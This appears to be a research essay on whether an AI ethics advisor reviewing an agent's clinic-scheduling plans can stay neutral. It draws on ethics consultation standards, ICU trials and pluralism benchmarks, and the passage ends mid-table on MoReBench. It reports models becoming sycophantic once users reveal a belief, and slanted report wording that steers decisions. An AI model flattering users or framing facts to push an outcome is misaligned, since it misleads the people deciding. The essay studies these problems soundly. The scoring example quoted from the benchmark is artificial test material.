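A framework advisor that only collects considerations seems to avoid taking a side. The clinic manager learns what a utilitarian, a Kantian and the others would say about the reordering, and she still makes the decision. Clinical ethicists have argued for decades about whether a consultant can advise on a patient's care without taking a side.

### Facilitators and advisers

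Gasparetto and colleagues recount that in 1983 a presidential commission expected the first hospital ethics committees in the US to review cases and make non-binding recommendations. Some clinicians saw this as an intrusion on the relationship between doctor and patient. Ethicists have since disagreed over whether consultants should use "soft" models, in which they facilitate discussion and mediate between people in conflict, or "hard" models, in which they make a recommendation.

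The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), which publishes professional standards for consultants, has changed its guidance on whether they may share their own moral views. In 1998 it let them do so when several options were acceptable, provided they justified the view and labelled it as their own. In 2011 it cautioned that recommending one of several justifiable options would be unacceptably authoritarian. Consultants should still advise against a clearly unethical plan, and they could suggest steps such as checking whether the patient is able to decide. In both editions of the standards, their central task was to help people identify the range of ethically acceptable options.

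ASBH has now published a third edition of its *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultation*. The draft it circulated for comment, titled *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*, keeps most of the 2011 position in milder language, though the final wording may differ. According to the draft, recommendations are often helpful, but consultants should be careful about recommending a single option when several are acceptable. In one example, a terminally ill patient wants to stop treatment but agrees to wait because her family is pressing her. The consultant may explain to the family why the patient's wishes matter, but should not unduly influence the patient's own decision. The draft describes the line between educating people and unduly influencing them as a fine one.

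Brummett and Salter (2019) report in *Taxonomizing Views of Clinical Ethics Expertise* that most US clinical ethics programmes offer recommendations, while European ethicists more often analyse cases afterwards and are reluctant to recommend anything.

### Four senses of neutrality

Part of the disagreement is over what "neutral" means. Gasparetto and colleagues distinguish neutrality toward the parties, the arguments, the values and the outcome. They accept versions of the first two and reject the other two.

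A consultant who is neutral toward the parties treats them fairly, respecting everyone involved and giving them an equal hearing. Gasparetto and colleagues add that her first duty is to the patient's good, so she should also find out whether relatives or staff are pursuing their own interests. In the waiting-list case, the scheduling agent writes the description and the manager reads the report, but the patients are represented only by their attendance records. An equal hearing would require somebody to ask them why they missed their appointments.

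An advisor can also be unfair by agreeing with its user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the opinions in about 1,200 Reddit threads and found that the models covered fewer of those opinions once a user had revealed a belief. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) adds that a model can represent many views across all its users and still repeat each user's own view to them. A manager who reveals a preference before asking for a survey of moral views may therefore get a less balanced one.

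Being neutral toward the arguments means being objective and transparent. The consultant gives sound reasons, knows the relevant policies and evidence, and may state her own opinion if she labels it as hers. For an AI advisor that reports several frameworks, this would mean making the best case for each theory in similar detail. That is difficult if the underlying model reasons better within some frameworks than others, because a poorly argued case makes the theory itself look weak.

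Neutrality toward values would mean having no preference about which norms guide the decision. A framework advisor cannot be neutral in this way, because its designers choose which theories it includes. The five theories in the waiting-list case leave out care ethics and Catholic moral theology, which many hospital staff and patients would want included. The designers were right to leave out the view that patients of one race deserve less care than others, but that choice is still a moral judgement.

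An advisor that was neutral toward the outcome would have no preference about what the parties finally do. An advisor would come close to this if it reported five verdicts in the same even tone for every proposal, even a plan to delete patients' records to hide the missed appointments. By the Society's standards, a human consultant should advise against such a plan. An AI advisor could at least state at the top of its report that none of its frameworks supports the plan, although whether it could say so depends on which frameworks it includes.

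Gasparetto and colleagues reject the last two senses as equivalent to moral indifference. They argue that indifference would make sense only if human reason could establish nothing reliable about right and wrong, and then a consultant would have no standard for calling any option acceptable. They also think ethics consultation shares medicine's goal, the good of the patient, and nobody expects a doctor to be indifferent to that. They prefer the word "advice" to "recommendation" because "advice" suggests people deliberating together.

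Gasparetto and colleagues' argument counts against indifference, but a consultant can withhold her opinion without being indifferent. She may be convinced that one option is best and keep quiet because the choice belongs to the patient. The argument doesn't show that such restraint is impossible or wrong.

Oversight does not require indifference either. In *The VALUE Study*, clinicians at an Italian hospital valued the ethics consultant as an outsider who could see what they missed while immersed in a case. They were describing independence, which is compatible with having a view, just as a judge can be independent of both parties and still rule against one of them. A gate has to favor some outcomes over others, so the dispute about neutrality matters most for advisory designs.

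### Pluralism and the expertise dispute

The case for an ethics consultant keeping her own view to herself rests on pluralism and autonomy. People who disagree about ending a treatment may each have good reasons, and many ethicists doubt that a consultant is better able to judge between them. She also has the hospital's authority, so a frightened family might take her suggestion as an instruction.

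Some critics extend this argument to the profession's own standards. *Values Frameworks as Ideal Types* endorses the bioethicist Ana Iltis's argument that "professional" values are treated as objective but are particular commitments like anyone else's. Shea (2024), in *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics*, argues that norms based on a consensus among bioethicists cannot avoid the problem of pluralism. That consensus may also be thin, since only sixty of the Society's roughly 1,600 members gave feedback on the 2011 edition, according to *An Introduction*, an article on ethics "after morality".

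These criticisms apply to facilitation as much as to recommendation. As Brummett and Salter point out, sceptics about ethics expertise deny that ethicists can establish and justify a range of acceptable options, which is what a facilitator claims to do. A facilitator who tells a family that they have three acceptable options has already judged a fourth unacceptable.

Whether anyone has this expertise depends partly on how it is defined. Iltis and Mark Sheehan define it as knowing what ought to be done. Sceptics reply that moral philosophers cannot agree on what makes an action right. Gasparetto and colleagues separate three levels: knowing the theories, literature and guidelines; being able to justify one solution as better than another; and practical wisdom, which means being a good person who acts well by second nature. They claim that consultants have the first two and leave open whether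 they have the third. A language model plausibly has the first, but sceptics direct most of their criticism at the second.

Agich (2009) argues in *The Issue of Expertise in Clinical Ethics* that the debate goes wrong by treating expertise as knowledge alone. He compares two people who know the same stretch of country. One can read a topographical map and knows about features far from any path. The other has walked and hunted there for years and knows the trails in detail, but little beyond them. Ethics consultation needs both kinds of knowledge, along with skills such as talking to a distressed family. A framework advisor has the map reader's kind of knowledge. Its report will probably be poor without the practical knowledge of the receptionist who takes calls from patients stranded at a bus stop.

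A framework advisor has one advantage over the facilitator. Its verdicts are conditional, such as "if contractualism is true, the reordering is wrong." The advisor can report this without claiming that contractualism is true or that any option is acceptable, so it needs less of the disputed expertise. But somebody still has to decide which conditionals are worth a busy manager's time, and she may well take the list as the range of respectable opinion.

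### Two accurate reports

Suppose the reordering would fill sixty empty slots a week and move 300 patients to the end of the list, many of whom have no transport. The advisor has reached its five verdicts, and a model now has to write them up. It might produce this:

> The proposal would fill sixty unused slots a week, and most patients would see a doctor sooner. A utilitarian would therefore approve it. A contractarian would accept it if patients without transport were first offered a lift. A Kantian, a virtue ethicist and a contractualist would object on behalf of the 300 patients who have repeatedly missed appointments, many of whom have no transport.

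Or it might produce this:

The proposal would send 300 patients to the end of the list, many of them because they cannot get to the hospital. A contractualist would reject it because some of these patients might never see a doctor. A Kantian would object that the hospital is using them to improve its figures. A virtue ethicist would object that nobody has asked why they were absent. A contractarian would refuse it unless the patients were first offered a lift. Only a utilitarian would approve, because it would fill sixty more slots a week.

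Both reports give the same verdicts and mention the transport. But the first opens with the benefit and puts three objections into one sentence, while the second gives each objection its own sentence and reason. The contractarian's condition is introduced with "if" in one report and "unless" in the other. In the first report the patients have "repeated absences", and in the second they "cannot get to the hospital". A manager would probably find it easier to approve the reordering after reading the first report.

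Some of these differences are easy to remove. The advisor could give every framework the same number of words and randomise their order, since alphabetical order would put act utilitarianism first and virtue ethics last in every report. The description of the facts is harder to fix, because even a plain statement can favour one side. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much of a budget should go to schools. An answer that only gives the current share, 30%, may read as an endorsement of 30%. Similarly, "These patients missed three appointments" is a factual statement that may read as blame.

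### How many views models cover

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues call the aim of surveying views fairly "Overton pluralism", after the Overton window, the range of opinions considered acceptable in public debate. An Overton-pluralistic response presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if there is some, though not conclusive, evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish this from steerable pluralism, where a model answers faithfully from whichever perspective the user requests, and distributional pluralism, where its answers match how common each opinion is in a population. A framework advisor needs steerable pluralism for each framework's verdict and something like Overton pluralism for the whole report.

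Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how well eight models represented different viewpoints on 60 contested questions. They recruited 1,208 people, representative of the US population. Each participant answered three questions in their own words, rated how well each model's response represented their view, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A response covered a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5, and the response's score was the share of viewpoints it covered. On gun control, for example, there were six groups, so a response that covered two of them scored 0.33.

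The eight models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of them had represented it raised the score only to 0.69. Newer models were not clearly better in late 2025. The researchers had another model predict the ratings for three of them on the 15 most political questions. Grok-4 got 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, compared with 0.22 to 0.36 for the original eight.

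These scores may understate what a framework advisor could do. Telling a model to cover five named theories would probably produce a wider survey than asking it an ordinary question, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the best way to elicit pluralistic answers for later work. The test is also demanding, since some people may have given a response a low rating because it also took the other side seriously. Lake, Choi and Durrett found in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that alignment training already pushes models towards longer answers that combine several of the original model's responses.

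Another result suggests that a report can seem balanced while covering fewer viewpoints. Readers tended to see models that covered more viewpoints as more politically slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. The comparison included only seven models, so this could easily be chance. But the researchers plausibly explain that a bland, centrist answer can look neutral precisely because it leaves out minority views.

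Evidence from 2026 is still thin. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) surveyed 70 works and found only four on Overton pluralism that met their criteria. All four used a general population rather than a particular country or social group. Wu and Bodhwani insist that any claim to cover the range of views must state whose views define the range. For framework advisors, moral philosophers defined it. A patient without a car may think that the hospital closed the nearest clinic and now owes her a bus, and an advisor could cover all five theories perfectly without mentioning that view. A coverage score would not reveal the gap, since studies of this kind do not discuss which topics the models leave out (*Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026).

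### Whether open rules are enough

Listing several frameworks therefore does not fully avoid taking a side. Political philosophers reached a similar conclusion about governments. John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he thought neutrality of effect impossible because institutions such as schools inevitably influence which ways of life flourish. Fisher and colleagues argue that AI cannot be fully politically neutral, partly because a middle position is still a position and inaction favours the stronger side. An inconclusive report on the waiting list likewise favours the default. If the agent reorders the list unless somebody objects, reporting only that reasonable people disagree allows the reordering to go ahead.

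A model can acknowledge the values on both sides of a dilemma and still consistently favor one option. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models and 25 physicians 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The models often acknowledged values on both sides, but 11 of the 12 gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. The test forced them to choose, and consistency is not a fault in itself. But a single model might write the surveys of moral views for hundreds of hospitals, and if its preferences affected the wording, they would bias all of those surveys in the same direction. Chandak and colleagues did not test for such an effect.

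Supporters of the advisor can reply that neutrality is a matter of degree, as Fisher and colleagues accept, and that openly stated rules are enough. The hospital could publish its list of frameworks, its reason for including each one, its rules on order and length, and the name of whoever describes the facts. This answers the problem of selection well, because a patients' group could see that care ethics is missing and ask for it. Fixing the rules in advance would also limit framework shopping.

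Rules on order and length are a weaker answer to the problem of wording. They would not stop a writer from choosing "repeated absences" over "cannot get to the hospital", and a manager who reads one version never sees the other. Fisher and colleagues similarly argue that when an AI system labels its own bias, the label helps users interpret an answer, but the biased content can still do harm. The Society seems to have come to share this doubt, since it relied on consultants labelling their opinions in 1998 but asked for more restraint in 2011. An easy remedy would be to have the model write the strongest accurate report for each side and show the manager both.

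### An experiment on presentation

A randomised experiment could measure how far presentation changes decisions, which determines how much any of this matters. Researchers would start with cases that divide experienced people, such as the 24 on which Chandak and colleagues' physicians split. Philosophers who defend each framework would approve every version of its verdict, so that no version was inaccurate. Hospital managers and ethics committee members would each receive one version at random. The versions would differ in one respect at a time: the order of the frameworks, the wording, the description of the facts, or the list of theories. One group would receive only the facts, and another would receive a slanted version with the selection rules printed at the top.

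If each reader judged one case, detecting a rise in approval from 50% to 60% would take just under 400 readers per version, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Showing that presentation shifts approval by no more than three percentage points would take nearly 5,000 per version. Having each reader judge several cases would reduce the number needed.

A shift of two or three points would mean that disclosing the rules is enough for most purposes. If the shift were twenty points, whoever writes the report would have a large influence on the decision, and the hospital would have to supervise the writer as well. If printing the rules did not reduce the shift, disclosure would not have fixed the problem. If the group that saw only the facts made the same decisions as everyone else, the reports would be harmless but useless.

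## What trials of hospital ethics consultation found

Hospital ethics consultants usually cannot stop a treatment, so trials of their work help test whether moral advice alone changes decisions. The main trials took place in intensive care units, where staff and relatives often disagree about how long to keep treating a patient who will probably die.

### Seven American hospitals

Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published the largest trial in 2003, which Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* describes. Nurses on their rounds looked for adult patients whose care had caused, or was about to cause, a conflict over values. In some cases, part of the team wanted to continue aggressive treatment and the rest wanted comfort care. In others, relatives disagreed about who should speak for the patient. The researchers enrolled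 551 patients and randomly assigned 278 to an offer of consultation and 273 to usual care. If the treating doctor agreed, a consultant analysed the conflict, presented several options to the people involved and left a note in the patient's chart.

The main results concern only patients who died before leaving the hospital. Those in the consultation group spent an average of 8.7 days in hospital, compared with 11.6 in the usual-care group. They spent 6.4 days in intensive care instead of 7.9, and 6.5 days on a ventilator instead of 8.2. They had about one day less of artificial feeding and fluids, but that difference could easily be due to chance. *Ethics consultations reduce time and procedures in intensive care* (2004) reports no change for survivors. At least 80% of the patients, relatives and staff who gave follow-up interviews found the consultations helpful.

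The two groups differed less than the design intended. Only 211 of the 278 patients offered a consultation had one, and 77 of the 273 in usual care also had one because staff could still request it. Uday Nanavaty, a critical care doctor commenting on the trial for Relias Media, thinks this makes it hard to attribute the effect to the consultations. But this mixing normally makes an effect look smaller than it is. The offer raised the share of patients who had a consultation from 28% to 76%. If the shares were similar among those who died, and the offer alone had no effect, each consultation shortened the stay in intensive care by about three days instead of one and a half.

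Nanavaty's other worry, that consultation may have increased deaths, is harder to dismiss. In the consultation group 63% of patients died, against 57.8% in usual care. This difference could also be chance, but the trial was too small to rule out an increase of up to about 13 percentage points. Deaths matter for the main results too, because those results compare only patients who died. Random assignment made the full groups alike, but if consultation affected who died, the patients who died were no longer comparable.

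### An ethicist for every long stay

Schneiderman also took part in the next large trial, which Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues reported in *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (2013). The trial included 384 patients at a San Francisco hospital who had been in intensive care for at least five days. A trained bioethicist joined the care of 174 of them, whether or not there was a conflict, and the other 210 had usual care. In the trial's registration, *Proactive ethics intervention to improve intensive care unit (ICU) care*, the investigators predicted that, among patients who died, those in the bioethicist's group would have shorter stays.

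According to Schildmann, Nadolny and colleagues in *Do we understand the intervention?* (2019), the ethicist reviewed the case, then contacted the patient, relatives and staff to look for disagreements or for circumstances that often lead to them, such as a patient losing the ability to make decisions. If she found a problem, she might supply missing information, help people talk to each other or raise the question of resuscitation. If that was not enough, she suggested a formal consultation. She followed each patient until discharge.

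The ethicist's involvement made no measurable difference. Patients who died had spent 11 days in intensive care in both groups. With the ethicist, they spent 14.6 days on a ventilator and their care cost $167,350, compared with 13.7 days and $164,670 without. Patients and staff rated the quality of care about the same in both groups.

Andereck and colleagues conclude that the approach is ineffective, but their data are too imprecise to support that. Only 108 patients died, and the reported p-value implies a margin of error of about five days either way for time on a ventilator. The trial could therefore have missed a reduction of 1.7 days, the size of the effect in the seven-hospital trial. Screening also dilutes any benefit because it includes patients who are not in conflict. If consultation shortened intensive care by a day and a half for patients in conflict, but only a quarter of long-stay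 patients were in conflict, the average reduction would be less than half a day.

### Two definitions of consensus

Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014), in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, randomised 62 patients from three surgical intensive care units in Taiwan, 33 to consultation and 29 to usual care. Consultants came only when a doctor or nurse asked for them, and they followed the facilitation model. Staff and relatives disagreed with each other in 37 of the 62 cases. The researchers reported that 28 of the 33 consultation cases ended in consensus about the goal of care, compared with 7 of the 29 usual-care cases.

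Those two figures measure different things. In the consultation group, Chen and colleagues recorded a consensus if the parties followed any option that the consultant had suggested. In the usual-care group, they recorded one if the patient or family and the staff agreed on any option. Suppose a consultant suggests either another week of treatment or a move to comfort care. The doctors choose comfort care, and the patient's daughter still objects. This could count as a consensus in the consultation group, but it would not in the usual-care group. An agreement on a plan that no consultant had suggested would count only in the usual-care group. A consultant who listed every realistic option would produce a "consensus" almost every time, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the consultations and how much from the different definitions.

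The researchers also got their information only from a nurse or junior doctor on the team, never from the family. They reply that staff did not know consensus was the outcome under study. However, staff still knew whether a consultant had come.

Another problem is that the trial's figures for total hospital stay include time before the conflict began, when a consultation could not yet have affected it. The median stay was 25 days with consultation and 70 without, a difference of 45 days. After the conflict began, the medians were 7 and 21 days, a difference of only 14. Medians do not subtract exactly, but the usual-care patients had apparently already been in hospital about a month longer when the conflict started. Time in intensive care after the conflict began is a fairer measure. Its median was 6 days with consultation and 20 without, which is still a large difference, though the trial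 was small.

| | Seven US hospitals | San Francisco | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brought in the ethicist | A conflict that nurses noticed | Five days in intensive care | A request from staff |
| Patients | 551 | 384 | 62 |
| Deaths, consultation against usual care | 63% against 58% | 32% against 25% | 79% against 72% |
| Days in intensive care, consultation against usual care | 6.4 against 7.9 (mean, patients who died) | 11 against 11 (patients who died) | 17 against 30 (median, all patients) |

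In all three trials, slightly more patients died in the consultation group, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Roughly pooling the trials gives a relative risk of death of 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.25. *Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults*, a larger analysis, pooled ten trials of ways to help relatives and others decide for a patient, and found a more reassuring relative risk of 1.03, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.08.

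### What the reviewers could conclude

*Can ethical case interventions improve healthcare?*, a 2019 review by Cochrane, an organisation known for strict standards of evidence, found only four randomised trials, with 1,165 patients in total. Three were American and the fourth was the Taiwanese trial. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low and said they could not determine whether ethics consultation works. None of the trials measured patients' quality of life, their involvement in decisions, or moral distress, which staff feel when they cannot act on their values.

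One American trial measured satisfaction with care. Among staff, 86.1% gave a high rating in the intervention group, compared with 81.4% in the control group. Among patients and the people deciding for them, 74.8% did so in the intervention group, compared with 83.6% in the control group. Both differences could be due to chance, but if they are real, the ethicist's involvement raised satisfaction among staff and lowered it among patients and the people deciding for them.

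Reviewers who accepted more kinds of evidence were more positive. *Outcomes of Ethics Consultations in Adult ICUs* (Au, Couillard and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 16 studies. It found that people reached consensus more often with a consultation and generally liked the service, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Clinical ethics consultations significantly reduce ICU length of stay*).

Two later reviews examined what researchers had measured. *Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees* (Crico, Sanchini and colleagues, 2020) found 29 articles and no standard tool for judging a committee's work. A third of the studies relied on users' satisfaction, and nearly all of those found that users were satisfied on average. But the users were mostly doctors and other staff, and only three studies had asked patients or relatives.

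In *Clinical ethics consultations*, Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022) collected 48 studies of ethics consultation and related services. The studies differed widely in what the ethicists did and in what counted as success, and few used a validated measure. Bell and colleagues want the field to agree on a core set of outcomes. Hospitals have expanded ethics consultation without waiting for the evidence, and the rate of consultations in the US has risen by 94% since 2000.

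Some evidence on moral distress has since come from a trial of staff discussions, rather than of consultation itself. In *Effects of ethics communication in health care*, Brännström, Isaksson and Fischer Grönlund (2025) randomised nine wards at a Swedish university hospital. On five of them, staff met for an hour each month to discuss a difficult case. After six months, their moral distress was no lower than that of staff on the other wards, but they rated their ethical climate higher, at 43.9 out of 60 against 36.8. Only 58 people completed all the questionnaires, fewer than the 70 the researchers needed, and everyone knew which group they were in.

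### Who decides that help is needed

Cochrane sorted the trials into "request-based" and "proactive" consultation. It counted both the seven-hospital trial and the San Francisco trial as proactive, although their triggers differed. In the seven-hospital trial, nurses had found a conflict before anyone offered a consultation, while in San Francisco the ethicist came because five days had passed. Only the seven-hospital trial found an effect, but the trigger may not be the reason, because the trials also differed in size, place and period.

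A framework advisor that checks everything an AI agent proposes resembles the San Francisco ethicist. Most proposals will contain nothing worth discussing, and the people who receive the reports will not have asked for them. A doctor who calls an ethicist because she is torn about a patient is probably much more willing to listen. An evaluation that averaged over all proposals might also find no benefit even if the advisor helped in the few cases that mattered.

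If ethics consultation waits for a request, staff may not make one, as a trial in Ghent illustrates. Benoit, De Pauw and colleagues (2024), in *Coaching doctors to improve ethical decision-making in adult hospitalized patients*, gave staff in ten hospital departments an electronic alert to flag patients whose treatment seemed excessive. The researchers needed 605 patients whom at least two doctors or nurses had flagged, but got only 125 out of 7,254. When they asked why, 75% of nurses said that attention to the study had faded, 44% mentioned fear of blaming doctors, and 43% did not believe that an alert would change anything for the patient.

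The coaching itself may have helped. Among the flagged patients in the main analysis, doctors wrote new orders limiting resuscitation and intubation for 29.7% with coaching and 19.6% without. But that analysis covered 83 patients, and the reported confidence interval is implausibly narrow for a sample that small. Staff ratings of the ethical climate did not change.

In the waiting-list case, neither the scheduling agent nor the clinic manager would have seen a reason to ask for advice, so an advisor that reviewed plans only on request would never have reviewed this one.

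Another possibility is to require advice for certain kinds of action. Since 2013, Kaohsiung Medical University Hospital in Taiwan has required an ethics consultation before staff withdraw life-sustaining treatment from any patient. *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,150 patients under this policy until 2020. Among those with neurological conditions, the average time from admission to consultation fell from 17 days to 12, and from consultation to withdrawal from 5 days to 2.6. But every patient in the study had a consultation, so the study cannot show how they would have fared without one. Staff may also have become quicker over the eight years for other reasons.

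A hospital could require a framework report for any change that moves patients to the end of a list, and skip it when the agent swaps two appointments. Human ethicists also have to choose their cases. In an article by Kusterbeck, a researcher named Butler says they cannot see every critically ill patient and suggests screening early for conflicts. A model could do that screening cheaply and call a person when it finds a conflict.

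Kaohsiung Medical University registered a randomised trial, *The Effect of Proactive Clinical Ethics Consultations on End-of-life Care*, to directly compare proactive consultation with consultation on request. It plans to include 224 participants, but the registry entry gives no results.

### Shorter stays and right decisions

Even a large, flawless trial that measured these outcomes would not show whether consultation led to morally better decisions. A patient who dies after six days in intensive care instead of eight may have avoided two days of treatment she never wanted or lost two days she did want, and her length of stay is the same in both cases.

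The trials call the extra treatment "nonbeneficial", which Andereck and colleagues define as life-sustaining treatment of patients who had been in intensive care for five days and died before discharge. Doctors can apply this definition only afterwards, because they do not know for certain during treatment who will die. It also leaves out any benefit other than survival. For example, two more days on a ventilator might give a patient's son time to fly home and say goodbye. Partly for this reason, the Kaohsiung policy lets families choose when treatment is withdrawn. Nanavaty recalls the mother of a dying woman asking, "What is the hurry to withdraw care?"

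Death rates are also hard to interpret. Researchers cite similar mortality with and without consultation as evidence that consultants are not hastening deaths. But if doctors had been treating patients against their wishes, good consultation would sometimes rightly lead to earlier deaths.

Satisfaction and consensus have similar faults as measures. Chen and colleagues point out that a doctor may be pleased with a consultation because the ethicist adopted his suggestion, and a family may be unhappy with a good one because it went against them. Staff and relatives can also reach a consensus to ignore the patient's earlier written wishes. An older list of outcomes for ethics consultation includes "ethicality", meaning roughly whether the decision was ethically right. When Chen and colleagues wrote, no study had reported an instrument for measuring it, and none of the trials here measured whether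 the decisions were right.

Bell and colleagues suggest that an outcome is easier to defend if it fits the patient's lasting values, or if it avoids harms that patients and clinicians both want to avoid. Researchers could partly assess decisions by checking them against patients' recorded wishes, but few patients have recorded any. In the study by Lin and colleagues, 50 of the 1,150 patients had an advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would want, and about 22% had expressed wishes about the end of life. For everyone else, someone would have to judge the decision on its merits.

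### Consultants on the same case

Ethics consultants are the obvious judges, but they may not agree with one another. *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state* (Fox, Daskal and Stocking, 2007) is a follow-up to an earlier survey, which gave people at a meeting of ethics consultants seven versions of one case. The patient was permanently unconscious, and the versions differed in what he had written beforehand and what his family wanted. The earlier survey's respondents broadly agreed on only one version, in which the patient's directive and his family both favoured stopping life-prolonging treatment, and 93% recommended stopping all of it.

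Answers to the other six versions varied considerably. None of the respondents followed the patient's directive every time. Their recommendations also depended on the family's wishes, the law, the use of resources, and whether the respondents would want such treatment themselves. The last influence is worrying because the advice a patient gets should not depend on which consultant is on duty.

In a much smaller study, *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, two American and two Japanese experts analysed the same case of a patient with Alzheimer's disease. All four tried to build consensus through facilitation, but they differed in their recommendations and in how they assessed the treatments and the person deciding for the patient. Four experts are too few to represent two countries, but the result suggests that consultants who share a method can still reach different conclusions.

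Hospital staff notice the variation too. *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests* surveyed staff at an American academic hospital. Some who would not call an ethicist again blamed the uneven quality of consultants and their recommendations. Others complained that they had received no specific recommendation, but a consultant who tries to stay neutral may think it right not to give one.

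This disagreement gives an AI advisor a possible advantage, since one model could at least give similar advice about similar patients. But if that advice is bad, the model could repeat the mistake in every similar case, whereas a hospital with several human consultants has some chance of noticing when one of them is wrong.

### Conversation and paper

If ethics consultation does shorten stays, the moral analysis may not be the reason. Schildmann and colleagues call consultation a "complex intervention", one with many interacting parts, and argue that researchers do not yet know which parts produce its effects. The San Francisco ethicist spent much of her effort on supplying information, improving communication and dealing with distress. *Ethics Consults*, a commentary on consultation in intensive care, describes the consultants as communication facilitators and mediators, and says that no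 ethicist arrived and told everyone what was right.

Support that doesn't involve an ethicist may have similar effects. Across nine trials in *Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults*, support for people deciding on a patient's behalf shortened intensive care by about two days among patients who died. Among all patients, six trials found no clear reduction. Reviewers also have trouble separating ethics consultation from other kinds of support. *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients*, another meta-analysis, classes both large ethics trials as "palliative care consultations". It also includes a French trial in which families got a brochure and a meeting about end-of-life care.

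A framework advisor's written report comes without a meeting. The closest test of writing alone is *Nudging Clinicians to Promote Serious Illness Communication for Critically Ill Patients* (Courtright, Singh and Dress, 2025), a trial of electronic prompts. It covered 3,500 hospital stays by seriously ill patients on ventilators in 17 intensive care units. One prompt asked doctors to record how well they expected the patient to be functioning in six months. The other asked whether they had offered comfort-focused treatment and, if not, why not. Some units used one prompt, and others later used both.

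The second prompt resembles the duty to reply that a hospital might impose on its clinic manager, because the doctor could carry on as before but had to give a reason. Doctors completed the form for 75% of patients. Neither prompt changed the length of hospital stays. With the prompt about comfort care, however, 10.9% of patients went on to a hospice, compared with 7.3% in usual care, and orders for comfort care came after 3.6 days instead of 4.5. Courtright and colleagues found changes in only these two of the 22 secondary outcomes they tested, so either result could be due to chance. But these are the two outcomes that a question about comfort care would be most likely to affect.

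These results don't show that conversation works where written material fails, because the studies differed in other ways. The prompts contained no moral argument, and the researchers counted every patient, whereas the seven-hospital trial found its effect only among those who died. The prompts may also have led some doctors to talk to the family. A framework report might lead to a similar conversation if it told the manager to ring the patients, but a report containing only five verdicts probably would not.

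### A trial of an AI advisor

A good trial would separate the report from the conversation. Researchers could recruit hospital clinics whose managers regularly decide on changes to appointments, and randomly assign each clinic to one of four arrangements:

- The manager decides as usual.
- The manager receives a framework report on the proposal and has to answer it in writing.
- The manager discusses the proposal with a receptionist and a patient representative, without a report.
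- The manager receives the report, answers it and has the discussion.

Several months later, a panel that includes patients would review each decision without knowing which arrangement the clinic had used. By then the researchers would have collected facts that the manager might have missed, such as why patients had not turned up. Each panel member would first judge alone whether a reasonable manager who had made proper enquiries could have made that decision. The researchers would report how often members disagreed. They would also count patients who never saw a doctor and acceptable changes that the process delayed, and would include everyone on the waiting list.

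Suppose the panel would reject 10% of decisions made without a report and 6% of those made with one. Detecting that difference at the usual significance level and power would take about 1,430 decisions. Decisions by the same manager tend to resemble each other, so a realistic number is closer to 2,800, from 140 clinics making 20 decisions each. Testing whether the report adds anything beyond discussion would take roughly four times as many decisions.

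The same trial could compare automatic reports with reports on request by randomly assigning each clinic that receives reports to one or the other. The researchers would have to count every decision in both groups, including those for which no manager asked for help. If they counted only the requests, they would judge the advisor only on cases where somebody already suspected a problem, and they would miss a plan like the reordering of the waiting list.

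## How well models reason within moral frameworks

Before anyone recruits 140 clinics to try out a framework advisor, they can check at less expense whether a model reasons within the frameworks it is given. A model told to reason as a Kantian might only give its usual opinion with the word "duty" added, in which case the five verdicts in its report would be one opinion in different words. The best evidence on this comes from *MoReBench*, released in October 2025, and from a dispute about what its scores mean.

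### How MoReBench marks an answer

The main benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, about 59% of them requests for advice and the rest cases in which the AI itself has to act. The marking works like this:

1. An expert in moral philosophy reads the scenario and writes at least 20 criteria for a good answer, without relying on any one moral theory. The 53 experts wrote 23,018 criteria in all.
2. The expert gives each criterion a weight from −3 to +3. Positive weights are for things a good answer contains, and negative weights are for things it should avoid.
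3. A second expert reviews and edits the list.
4. A model answers the scenario.
5. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, compares the answer with each criterion and returns yes or no.
6. The score is the weight of the criteria the answer got right, as a percentage of the total weight. An answer gets a negative criterion right by not doing what it describes.

In one scenario, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to continue to the summit, where the team could collect valuable medical data. Alex, the most reliable climber, is showing early signs of altitude sickness. An answer earns 3 points for considering that if the strongest climber is ill, others may be in danger too. It forfeits 3 points if it recommends leaving Alex behind with a colleague. Of the 51 possible points, 6 are for avoiding what two negative criteria penalize, so a blank page would score about 12%.

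The AI judge agreed with an expert's marks about as well as a second expert did, so the judge is probably not the weak point. Each criterion belongs to one of five dimensions, and 14 models from 2025 produced these averages:

| Dimension | Reasoning traces | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying what matters | 52.7% | 68.9% |
| Clear reasoning | 53.6% | 72.1% |
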